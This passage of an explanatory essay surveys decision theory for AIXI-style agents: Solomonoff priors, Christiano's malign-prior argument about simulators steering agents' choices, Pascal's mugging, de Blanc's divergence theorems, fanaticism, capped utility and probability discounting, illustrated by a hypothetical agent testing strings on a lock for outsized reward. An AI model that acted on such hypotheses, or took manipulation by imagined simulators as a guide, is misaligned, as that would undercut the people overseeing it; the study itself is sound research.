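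Even one-off payoffs cancel exactly only if the opposing hypotheses have equal priors. A three-bit difference in program length makes one hypothesis eight times as probable as its opposite, and the choice of programming language can easily produce such a difference. Random signs don't guarantee cancellation either. If 10,000 equally probable hypotheses each promise a gain or a loss of the same size from some action, and each sign is independently random with even odds, the typical remainder is about 100 times the contribution of a single hypothesis. An agent that has to give up real reward to take the action can ignore this remainder when the probabilities are tiny, but an agent that thinks it gives up nothing by acting has only the remainder to guide its choice.

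A broader version of the claim appeals to very long programs. A program longer than the agent's whole history can store that history digit by digit and then continue in any way. With so many random continuations, every action should look about equally good on average. This may be true, but for an agent with a billion bits of experience, it concerns only hypotheses with weights of around 2^(−1,000,000,000). Model 3 is only about 100 bits longer than the simplest explanation, so its weight is nowhere near that small.

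Limits on reward can also make the possible gains and losses unequal. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that normally gets 0.1 can gain nine times as much from a permanent change as it can lose, so it has reason to try strange action sequences even if good and bad surprises are equally likely. An agent that normally gets 0.9 can lose nine times as much as it can gain.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) exploit this in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The real rewards in their design lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. If L is 99, an agent used to getting 0.5 can gain at most 0.5 per step by trying something new, but under its prior it could lose 99.5. After long experience of good rewards it avoids novelty, and when its expected reward falls below a fixed level it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that,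 for sufficiently simple kinds of event, the agent's own reward-maximising policy will never cause one before the mentor has. Such an agent would not enter arbitrary strings to see what happens, even though its prior contains a hypothesis for each of them.

### What if the agent also predicts its own actions?

The free channel is a design choice, and some researchers want to remove it because a real machine is part of the world it is trying to predict. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct way to remove it, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. A hypothesis then gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its rewards, so a model that simulates the agent's own computer gains weight that it would not gain under standard AIXI.

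No hypothesis in joint AIXI's prior can compute its actions, so the usual learning guarantees do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They tested the predictor in a very simple environment, where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. The adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI does not learn this rule, by consulting the predictor's forecasts before each action. At infinitely many steps, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. Standard AIXI does learn the rule, because its prior gives a fixed weight to the program "copy the action", which always predicts the reward correctly.

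The probabilities that the Solomonoff prior gives to the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter showed that rescaling them to add up to 1 makes joint AIXI's predictions correct in the limit in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Rescaling does not change the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible rewards. The original predictor's error in the copying environment therefore came from the probability it gave to the sequence ending, rather than from the probability it gave to the wrong reward.

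Neither theorem settles Christiano's prediction. A deployed joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose the damaging ones. More importantly, both theorems are about how well the agent predicts the results of the actions it takes. Models 1, 2 and 3 agree about these results until the agent outputs the special string, so an agent could predict perfectly for years and still believe almost anything about strings it has not tried. But if the repaired joint AIXI keeps testing and the tests keep failing, the positive theorem implies that the probability it assigns to the next test failing will approach 1. That will eventually end the tests if they use up reward, but not necessarily if they appear to use up none.

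Later work removes the failure in a different way, with a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers questions about what programs would output, including programs that consult the same device, and may answer at random where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a Solomonoff predictor with such an oracle learns any computable rule, deterministic or random, for selected digits of a sequence, even if an adversary picks all the others. If the description of the rule and a fixed overhead total 100 bits, the predictor is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 of the selected digits on average. Whether the ordinary predictor can learn random rules in this setting remains open.

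*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Its main convergence result is that these predictions approach the truth if the agent's prior includes its actual universe. Again, this result applies to what the agent observes, not to the action sequences it never tries.

An agent that is uncertain about its own future actions can also be less willing to test a long string. Wyeth gives the example of an agent that swims very well and would like to reach another island. It plans one step at a time and predicts its later actions. Because it is not sure that it will swim rather than let itself sink once it is in the water, it may never jump in. Similarly, if an agent at the lock gives itself a 90 per cent chance of pressing each remaining key correctly, it has only about a 14 per cent chance of finishing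 a string of 20 keys after pressing the first. It therefore needs a much better reason to start than an agent that trusts itself to carry out a plan.

### Simulators that reward chosen actions

The strings in Model 3 and its relatives are arbitrary, but in other hypotheses someone rewards particular actions on purpose. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post whose writer doubts the argument, traces it to a 2016 blog post by Christiano. In the argument, a civilisation in a simple universe, usually called Adversaria, wants to influence agents in other universes. It runs many simulations of those agents and intervenes just after they make important decisions. An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior has to take seriously that it may be in one of these simulations, where how well it does depends on whether it acts as the simulators wish. Pairing each hypothesis with its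 opposite is less convincing here, because the simulators have reasons for what they reward and nothing guarantees that equally many others want the reverse.

Wyeth at first rejected the argument, and explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) why he now finds it harder to dismiss. A program that predicts what a robot will see has to specify where in the universe the robot's sensors are. The Solomonoff prior doesn't favor inhabited planets over, say, the insides of stars, so specifying an inhabited planet takes extra bits. Simulators who care only about decision makers would pick out inhabited planets anyway, so the simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits to specify the location. If this saved ten more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria, the agent would consider it about a thousand times more probable that it was in a simulation than not.

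It is unclear whether the discount is ever that large. Wyeth lists several conditions that the simulators would have to meet. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because a program needs many bits to specify a very late moment. They must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about universes they can never visit. The agent must also be able to work out what they want. Even then, only a few moments have short descriptions, so the moments at which an intervention takes few bits to specify become rare, and an agent that sees no interventions should eventually conclude that none are coming. Wyeth warns that this could take many years, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

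If the argument does work, changing the prior may not be enough to avoid the problem. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the conclusion depends little on the Solomonoff prior, and that a more general argument can replace the part that uses it. An agent with a different prior would then face the same problem if that prior gave significant probability to being in a simulation.

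## What happens when the promised payoff has no upper limit?

Most of the limits on testing described so far depend on a cap on reward. Suppose instead that a working string could multiply the lever's reward by any number M. A test is worth running when the string's probability exceeds about n/(H(M − 1)). A large enough M brings this threshold as close to zero as one likes.

If a string's exception takes 1,000 bits to specify, its probability is about 10^(−301). If the string only doubled the reward, the agent would have no reason to consider it. A program in which the string multiplies the reward by 10^1,000 must also specify that number, which might take another 50 bits. At a horizon of a million steps, the expected gain from trying the string is then more than 10^689 units, and the agent still gives up only ten units to try it.

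### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named and described the general problem in a 2007 post. He used Knuth's up-arrow notation, a compact way to write very large numbers. Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. If each character of the description takes eight bits, adding the third arrow divides the hypothesis's Solomonoff weight by 256, while the number grows from under eight trillion to one with far more digits than the universe has atoms.

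In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this hypothesis is very complex, since our world would have to be a simulation inside a universe with enormous computing power, and the stranger would have to be in contact with whoever runs it. But multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by even a probability with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible still leaves practically 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried that an AI that calculated this way would have no instinct that something had gone wrong.

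Bostrom's dialogue shows that a bigger promise gains the mugger nothing if its probability falls faster than the promise grows. The mugger's first offers fail for this reason. Pascal gives him a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the ten livres in the wallet. Pascal answers that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. The mugger therefore claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise at all. Pascal answers one in ten quadrillion. This probability doesn't depend on what the mugger promises, so he can raise the offer until it has an expected surplus of 99 happy days.

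Pascal could have assigned lower probabilities to larger promises. Under the Solomonoff prior, this would soon stop protecting him as the promises grew, because a promise of 3↑↑↑3 days takes hardly any more bits to describe than a promise of ten quadrillion.

Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, needs an infinite reward, and many replies to it depend on the reward being infinite. One reply is that infinite value may not make sense. Another is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards on all sides cancel out. When Bostrom's Pascal raises doubts about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite payoffs have definite sizes, so opposing hypotheses cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and the previous section gave several reasons why they usually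 would not.

### De Blanc's two theorems

Bostrom's mugger makes one offer with a definite expected value. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that when an agent considers every computable hypothesis at once, its expected utilities may not exist.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, starts with a simple agent that feeds a whole number into an unknown function and gets a whole number back. Its utility depends on the output. The agent has seen the outputs for some inputs and considers every computable function that fits them. A computable rule gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each of these functions. The absolute value of the agent's utility function is never below that of some unbounded computable function. The expected utility of any new input is then an infinite sum that does not converge.

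The proof compares how fast payoffs grow with how fast probabilities shrink. It numbers all programs and defines B(j) as the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. De Blanc compares this sequence to the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to compute. No computable function f can stay above B forever, because a program could look up its own number j in the list, compute f(j) and return something larger, which would make B(j) greater than f(j).

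De Blanc next takes the program that produced B(j) and builds a hypothesis from it. This hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen and predicts an output worth at least B(j) for the new input. Its probability is at least 1/q(j), for some computable function q. Since B(j) is at least as large as q(j) for infinitely many values of j, infinitely many hypotheses each contribute 1 or more to the sum, which therefore never settles on a value. (If the utility function is unbounded below, the contributions may be −1 or less instead.)

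The second theorem covers agents like AIXI, which act repeatedly. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) lets utility depend on the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment some probability, again with a computable lower bound. Utility is unbounded, and for any chosen amount, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees more. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, expected utility is always undefined. The agent therefore cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. Standard AIXI avoids this problem only because its rewards have an upper limit.

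The environments in de Blanc's proof deliver their payoffs whatever the agent does, so comparing two policies hypothesis by hypothesis removes them, as it removed Christiano's Model 2. But a small change to the construction gives environments that deliver their payoffs only if the agent presses a key next, and others that do so only if it pulls the lever. The differences between the two policies then also include infinitely many terms of 1 or more, and infinitely many of −1 or less.

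Experience does not help either. An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, shows this with a family of programs. Each program contains a full copy of the agent's history and then simulates one long happy life m↑↑↑m times. The history and the fixed instructions take C bits, and specifying m takes about log₂ m more, so the program's weight is roughly 2^(−C)/m. Its contribution to expected utility is proportional to (m↑↑↑m)/m, and the sum over m diverges. If rewards were capped, an agent with long experience could safely ignore these programs because their weights are so small, but here they dominate the expected utility.

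De Blanc lists four ways expected utilities might be kept from diverging. The agent could have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest change and which guarantees convergence. It could consider fewer hypotheses. Its utility function could be uncomputable. For instance, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions were the length of its shortest program, utility would be unbounded, but every policy would still have a finite expected utility. Utility could also depend on something other than perceptions. De Blanc considers the reliance on perceptions perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it resembles caring about how one perceives one's family and friends instead of about the people themselves. But dropping this assumption does not guarantee convergence. The draft's utility function counts happy lives whether or not the agent perceives them, and its expected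 utilities also diverge.

### Why the agent cannot decide what to test

An agent with unbounded utility and a Solomonoff-type prior has an equally overwhelming reason to try every string on the lock. If the expected prize is infinite, no finite prize in hand makes stopping worthwhile. Weitzman's rule then gives no order for the tests, because every string has the same infinite reservation price. Some hypotheses also promise a vast payoff after the next thousand pulls of the lever, so the agent can't tell whether it should explore at all.

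A real machine would consider only finitely many hypotheses, which keeps the sums finite, but its choice would depend on where its list ended. Suppose a 100-bit program promises 10^100 units for string s, and a 110-bit program promises 10^1,000 units for string t. The second has about a thousandth of the first one's weight but contributes about 10^897 times as much expected utility. A machine that stops at 105 bits would enter s, and one that continues to 115 bits would enter t. At 120 bits it might find a program that promises 10^10,000 units for a third string, so more computation would keep changing the answer without improving it.

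Failed tests don't end the search. The earlier limit on the number of worthwhile tests relied on a minimum chance of success, and without a cap on the payoff there is no such minimum. Suppose every failure makes the agent a million times more sceptical of all large promises. Raising the promised payoff from 10^1,000 to 10^9,999 adds only a few bits to a program, but makes up for almost 1,500 such failures.

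### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

A related problem arises even without the Solomonoff prior and its infinitely many hypotheses, when the probabilities are known exactly and there are only finitely many outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent.

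After 693 trades, the ticket promises 10^693 years of life and has about a 50% chance of working. After 4,603 trades, the chance is 1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years, but the chance is below 10^(−21) and the person almost certainly dies that night. Someone who maximises expected years of life accepts every trade, because each one multiplies the expected years by 9.99.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless (others say fanatical), meaning that it recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. It may be timid, meaning that at some point it allows refusing a trade like the devil's no matter how large the payoff. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

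An agent that maximises expected value is timid if value has an upper bound and fanatical if it does not. The paradox does not by itself refute expected utility theory, since someone who rejects fanaticism can keep the theory and bound the utility function. The next section covers the drawbacks of such a bound.

Beckstead and Thomas give another chain of trades that is harder to break than the devil's. Suppose a mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version saves 10,000 with probability 9.9 per cent and 999 with probability 0.1 per cent. The next version saves 100,000 or 998, with the same probabilities. Each step multiplies the lives saved in the likelier case by ten and loses one life in the other, so each seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 9.9 per cent and otherwise nobody. A timid theory that rejects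 trading the original mechanism for this one must also reject one of the steps.

Fanaticism has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. But every prize is finite, so a player with unbounded utility would prefer the gamble to any prize it can give, and would swap whatever they had won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that fanatics face the same problem even if they don't calculate expected values. A fanatic can always find a prize so large that a 1/2^n chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain, and can use these prizes to build a gamble of the same kind.

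Fanaticism also leads to Pascal's wager. A fanatic prefers any chance, however small, of a large enough finite payoff to a sure finite good. An infinite payoff at the same probability would be even better, so the fanatic must also prefer any chance of it to every finite good.

Someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false might still have to act on it. If they give a one per cent probability to a theory with unbounded value and weigh theories by expected utility, a payoff 100 times larger makes up for their doubt. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any credence in fanaticism makes a person behave like a fanatic under this approach to moral uncertainty, though they mention other approaches that avoid this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) draws the same conclusion in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*.

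### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) considers a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life. The alternative is research into a form of matter that might, in the very distant future, sustain infinitely many happy lives or a vast finite number of them. The chance that the donation makes the difference could be one in 10^100. Choosing the research seems absurd, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a one per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

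Another objection is that a person faces too few long shots in one lifetime for the wins to balance the losses. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life. He thinks it is much weaker in ethics, where many people make such choices and the rare successes benefit the whole world.

His arguments do not assume that we should maximise expected value. One of them concerns scale. Suppose a theory holds that no payoff with a one-in-a-billion chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If the theory still prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some number of lives, V, to saving one life for certain, it must drop that preference when both payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, although the probabilities and the ratio between the payoffs are the same.

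The theory could avoid this result if it implied that no payoff at one in a billion is better than even the tiniest sure good. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, where no payoff at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial payoff at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than fanaticism.

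Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories can make the ranking of our options depend on events we cannot affect. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain n happy lives with probability p, and otherwise none. Our first option adds n lives here with a far smaller probability q, in a case where the galaxy is empty. Our second option adds a far larger number N with probability p, in the case where the galaxy is inhabited. The second option therefore adds far more lives with a far higher probability. Counting the lives in the galaxy, however, the first option gives n lives with probability p + q, and the second gives n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. For some such numbers, a timid theory has to say that the second option is no better. It would rank the same two options differently if the galaxy were certain to be empty.

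Wilkinson's related "Indology" argument relies on uncertainty about the past, such as how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is not better than some safe option. But with the right kind of uncertainty about the past added to both, the long shot has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some, so it is the better choice. Yet a historian who learned exactly what had happened would no longer rank the long shot above the safe option, whatever the discovery was. Wilkinson considers it irrational to hold a ranking while knowing that any answer would overturn it.

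### Russell's objections

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that the general principles behind both arguments lead to problems. The galaxy argument relies on the principle that unaffected events elsewhere should never change which gamble is better. Suppose W is a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. X and Y are gambles with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each case, so they create 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either X or Y. If events elsewhere don't matter, W here plus a second copy of W in another galaxy must be better than X here plus Y there.

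Now suppose one more coin toss decides how many lives X and Y create. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Both still have the right probabilities. For example, X creates one life half the time and three lives a quarter of the time. But X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, which is what the two copies of W create. The principle therefore implies that one arrangement is better than another that creates the same total number of lives in every case.

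Wilkinson's Indology argument for fanaticism has a more direct problem, because it relies on a principle that implies fanaticism is false. The principle is that if one option would not be better than another whatever we learned, it is not better now. Fanaticism violates this when we compare two independent St Petersburg gambles, the second with slightly larger prizes. The second is better before anyone tosses a coin. But whatever its result turns out to be, it will then be worth only a finite prize, and the first gamble, still unresolved, is better than any finite prize.

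Restricted versions of these principles still support fanaticism. For instance, a version of the galaxy argument works even if events elsewhere are irrelevant only when every gamble has finitely many outcomes. Russell asks why anyone should trust the restricted principle once the general one has failed, and does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. He writes, "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange." Wilkinson's later reply, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the premises of an argument of this kind against Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell, and maintains that the argument remains compelling.

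Russell's objections seem to show that fanaticism does not follow from principles we already had to accept, but they do not refute it, and a bounded utility function also has odd consequences. De Blanc's theorems are the more serious problem for an agent at the lock. When there is only one mugger, an agent that accepts fanaticism can hand over its wallet. But with a Solomonoff-type prior and a computable, unbounded utility function, some hypothesis promises an enormous payoff for every string, and for the lever too, so accepting fanaticism does not help the agent choose among them.

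## Does capping utility or ignoring tiny probabilities solve the problem?

Capping utility prevents the divergent sums in de Blanc's theorems. If every outcome's utility lies between −C and C, so does any weighted average of those utilities, however many hypotheses the agent considers. Every string on the lock therefore has a definite expected utility, and raising a promised payoff beyond the cap does not increase it further.

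Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, proposed capping utility in 1728, in a letter that appears in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In his version of the St. Petersburg gamble, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and each toss adds half a coin to the expected winnings. Cramer supposed that no sum would please him more than 2^24 coins, about 17 million. The first 24 tosses then contribute 12 coins and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the gamble is worth 13 coins.

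Cramer also tried valuing money by its square root, which lowers the price to just under three coins. The square root has no upper limit, so this works only if the prizes grow slowly enough. If they quadrupled with each toss instead of doubling, the expected value would be infinite again. Giving less weight to unlikely prizes has the same weakness, as Beckstead and Thomas show for a leading theory of risk aversion. If a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, a prize a million times larger offsets the reduction.

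### Two ceilings at the lock

Suppose the agent has a million steps and does not discount, and its utility is its total reward up to a ceiling. As before, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "no string works" and spreads the rest evenly over all 2^20 strings. A working string immediately gives enough reward to reach the ceiling.

If utility is capped at one million units, a working string adds at most 500,000 to what the lever would bring. Each string has about a one-in-2.1-million chance of working. The agent therefore stays at the lever, because trying a string gains about a quarter of a unit on average and gives up ten.

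If the ceiling is one trillion units, the same attempt gains about 477,000 units on average, so the agent tries one string after another until one works or its million steps run out. It has time for 50,000 strings, which gives it a 2.4 per cent chance of finding a working one. If none works, it ends with nothing, although the lever would have brought it 500,000 units.

A high ceiling, like a long horizon, makes very improbable strings worth trying. With a ceiling of a trillion, a string is worth trying if its probability exceeds about one in 100 billion. In the original lock example, where a working string only doubles the reward, an agent would need a horizon of two trillion steps to have the same threshold. Under the Solomonoff prior, the length of the longest exception worth testing rises from 15.6 bits to about 36.5.

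The ceiling does exclude the most extreme hypotheses. The earlier exception of about 1,050 bits, which predicts 10^1,000 times the reward, would not be worth testing even with a ceiling of 10^100 units. But a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that look fanatical, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen notes in the online overview *Tiny probabilities of great value*.

### Where should the ceiling be?

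An agent's designer chooses its utility cap, such as the limit of 1 on reward per step in standard AIXI. A person's cap should reflect what the person values. Cramer thought he could find his own by asking how much wealth would satisfy him, but he admitted that 100 million coins would please him more than 10 million.

Some defenders of bounded utility claim that real preferences are already bounded. On this view, people would refuse to pay Pascal's mugger even if someone convinced them that the probability of his story was greater than one divided by the number of lives he threatens, just as an agent with bounded utility would. Beckstead and Thomas find an upper bound less plausible for goods other than extra years of one's own life, and a lower bound less plausible still, because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad. There may well be a limit to how much any one person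 can care, but that does not limit how much is at stake for everyone else.

Another defence of bounded utility is that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require it (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). One axiom, continuity, requires that a small enough chance of something wonderful, with a poor outcome otherwise, be worse than a sure outcome in between. A gamble of infinite value breaks this rule, since any chance of it is better than every ordinary prize. *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post, modifies the axioms to allow unbounded utility while yielding the same probabilities and utilities wherever Leonard Savage's axioms apply. Whether utility must be bounded therefore seems to depend on which axioms one accepts.

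### What an agent near its ceiling refuses

Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Suppose utility has a ceiling, and every 100 million years of happiness halves the remaining distance to it. After 10^10 years, only about 10^(−30) of the ceiling is left to gain. A second of happiness at the start of a life is worth about 2 × 10^(−16) of the ceiling, so if a second of misery is equally bad, the agent should choose the first gamble.

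A defender can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about such long lives, and that a ceiling far above anything attainable would never affect ordinary choices. But raising the ceiling makes more long shots worth testing, as the lock example showed, so no ceiling avoids both problems completely.

A ceiling can also lead an agent that wants to maximise total well-being to choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some. Kosonen proves that this will sometimes happen if the agent bounds the utility of that total. Suppose a million people can either each have ten more years of good life for certain, or toss one coin that gives them all 21 years or none. If they care only about expected years, they all prefer the toss. But an agent with a ceiling of ten million years in total chooses the certain option, because it reaches the ceiling and the toss has only half that expected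 utility.

A cap on utility can even make an agent favor long shots it would otherwise reject. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, the historians of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation faked them. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance of this, and helping someone adds a trillion times less utility if the records are true, because the world is then so close to the cap. Helping 1,000 people only if the records are false is then worth about 1,000 times as much as helping a billion people only if the records are true.

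If an agent at the lock had a cap on its total lifetime reward, it would face a similar situation once it had almost certainly reached the cap. More reward would matter only if its record of past rewards was wrong, so it would act on that unlikely possibility. Standard AIXI avoids this because it caps the reward at each step separately, so rewards already received do not make later ones less valuable.

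### AIXI with other utility functions

In *Value Under Ignorance* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter prove that their generalised AIXI, which maximises a utility over whole histories, has a best policy if that utility is continuous. Continuity means that, along any infinite history, the utilities still possible after the first n steps converge to a single value as n grows.

Continuity in this sense implies that utility has an upper bound. Suppose it had none. Only finitely many actions and observations are possible at each step, so at least one first step would leave utility unbounded, then at least one second step after it, and so on. Along the resulting infinite history, the range of possible utilities would never narrow, which contradicts continuity. The theorem therefore covers many goals that are not sums of rewards, but none with unlimited payoffs.

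Capping utility does not by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does. The reward is always below 1, but waiting one more step always increases it, so no policy is best. This utility function is bounded but not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its final reward could still be zero or almost 1.

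Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to value the probability that goes missing when a program in AIXI's prior stops producing output. The usual interpretation is that this is the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

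The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their environments, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). If the agent treats an ending as death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Under the pessimistic interpretation, the agent assumes it will still get 1 per step after the predictions stop, because 1 is the smallest reward in this environment. This raises the value of action 2 to 4/3, so the agent should switch to it.

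The two interpretations agree if rewards can be zero but never negative. If all rewards are negative, an agent that treats missing predictions as death may prefer to die, because zero is the best reward it can get. At the lock, it would have reason to test strings that might switch it off, whereas a pessimistic agent would avoid them.

Pessimism also has problems. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions, agents who dislike unknown odds will give up something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

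### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the original version of the St Petersburg gamble, did not think Cramer had found the real reason people refuse to pay much for it. He thought they treat a very small chance of winning as impossible and a very probable loss as certain. He had already written in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Philosophers call this approach small-probability discounting or Nicolausian discounting.

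Bernoulli tried to derive the threshold from the observation that no sensible man would pay 20 coins to play. Such a man must regard prizes of 32 coins or more as impossible. Their probabilities add up to 1/32, so he should also ignore the 1/32 chance of winning 16 coins, which makes the gamble worth 2 coins. When Bernoulli repeated the argument in 1732, he kept the 16-coin prize and got 2½. He admitted that nobody could fix an exact limit, since there is hardly more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero than a chance of 1/99.

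Later writers still proposed thresholds below which probabilities could be ignored. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably differ.

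Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, because people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits this but does not require it. In the simplest version, the agent assumes that no outcome with a probability below a threshold will happen, scales up the remaining probabilities and then maximises expected utility.

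With a probability threshold, an agent using a Solomonoff prior considers only finitely many hypotheses, so its expected utilities no longer diverge, but they can still be enormous. Monton's threshold keeps every hypothesis with a program of up to 50 bits. If one of these predicted 3↑↑↑3 units of utility for entering 20 zeros, the agent would have to try it, unless another predicted even more for a different action. Beckstead and Thomas point out more generally that an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 and no cap on utility will still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff.

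### How finely should outcomes be divided?

Suppose a discounting agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and a string has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working. The agent should count this chance. But if a working string pays one of 100 equally likely prizes, ranging from 1,000,001 to 1,000,100 units, each prize has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An agent following the simplest version of the rule therefore ignores every prize, even though it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting more than a million units.

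Kosonen discusses grouping outcomes that have equal utility and treating each group as one outcome. This helps if the prizes differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a light on the machine, but not here, where they differ slightly in value. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better repair, called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends. It ignores a good outcome if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and a bad one if the chance of doing at least that badly is. In this example it ignores only the ten or so largest prizes, so the string is still worth about 900 units.

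*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) objects that an agent won't accept any bet on a possibility to which it has assigned zero probability. Tail discounting partly answers this objection because it also uses the ignored outcomes to break ties. The agent therefore accepts a free ticket for an ignored prize, but it still won't pay one unit for a ticket, however large the prize.

Tail discounting gives strange results near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would rank no higher than creating a single life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting, including tail discounting, leads either to fanatical choices or to cycles, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid this dilemma.

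### Small chances that add up

In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of success. If every operator ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, none of them will try, even though the probability of stopping the asteroid would be 99.995 per cent if they all did.

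Small risks of harm add up in the same way. Kosonen describes someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys the excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so the shot looks good for each of them, even though it will probably injure someone.

The best available repair is to ask whether the whole group has a significant chance of making a difference. Under this test, each operator should fire. But the right choice for one operator then depends on what other people can do, even people far away whom the operator cannot influence. With the same chance of success, an operator should fire if there are a million others but do nothing if theirs is the only defence system on Earth.

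### Paying to lose an option

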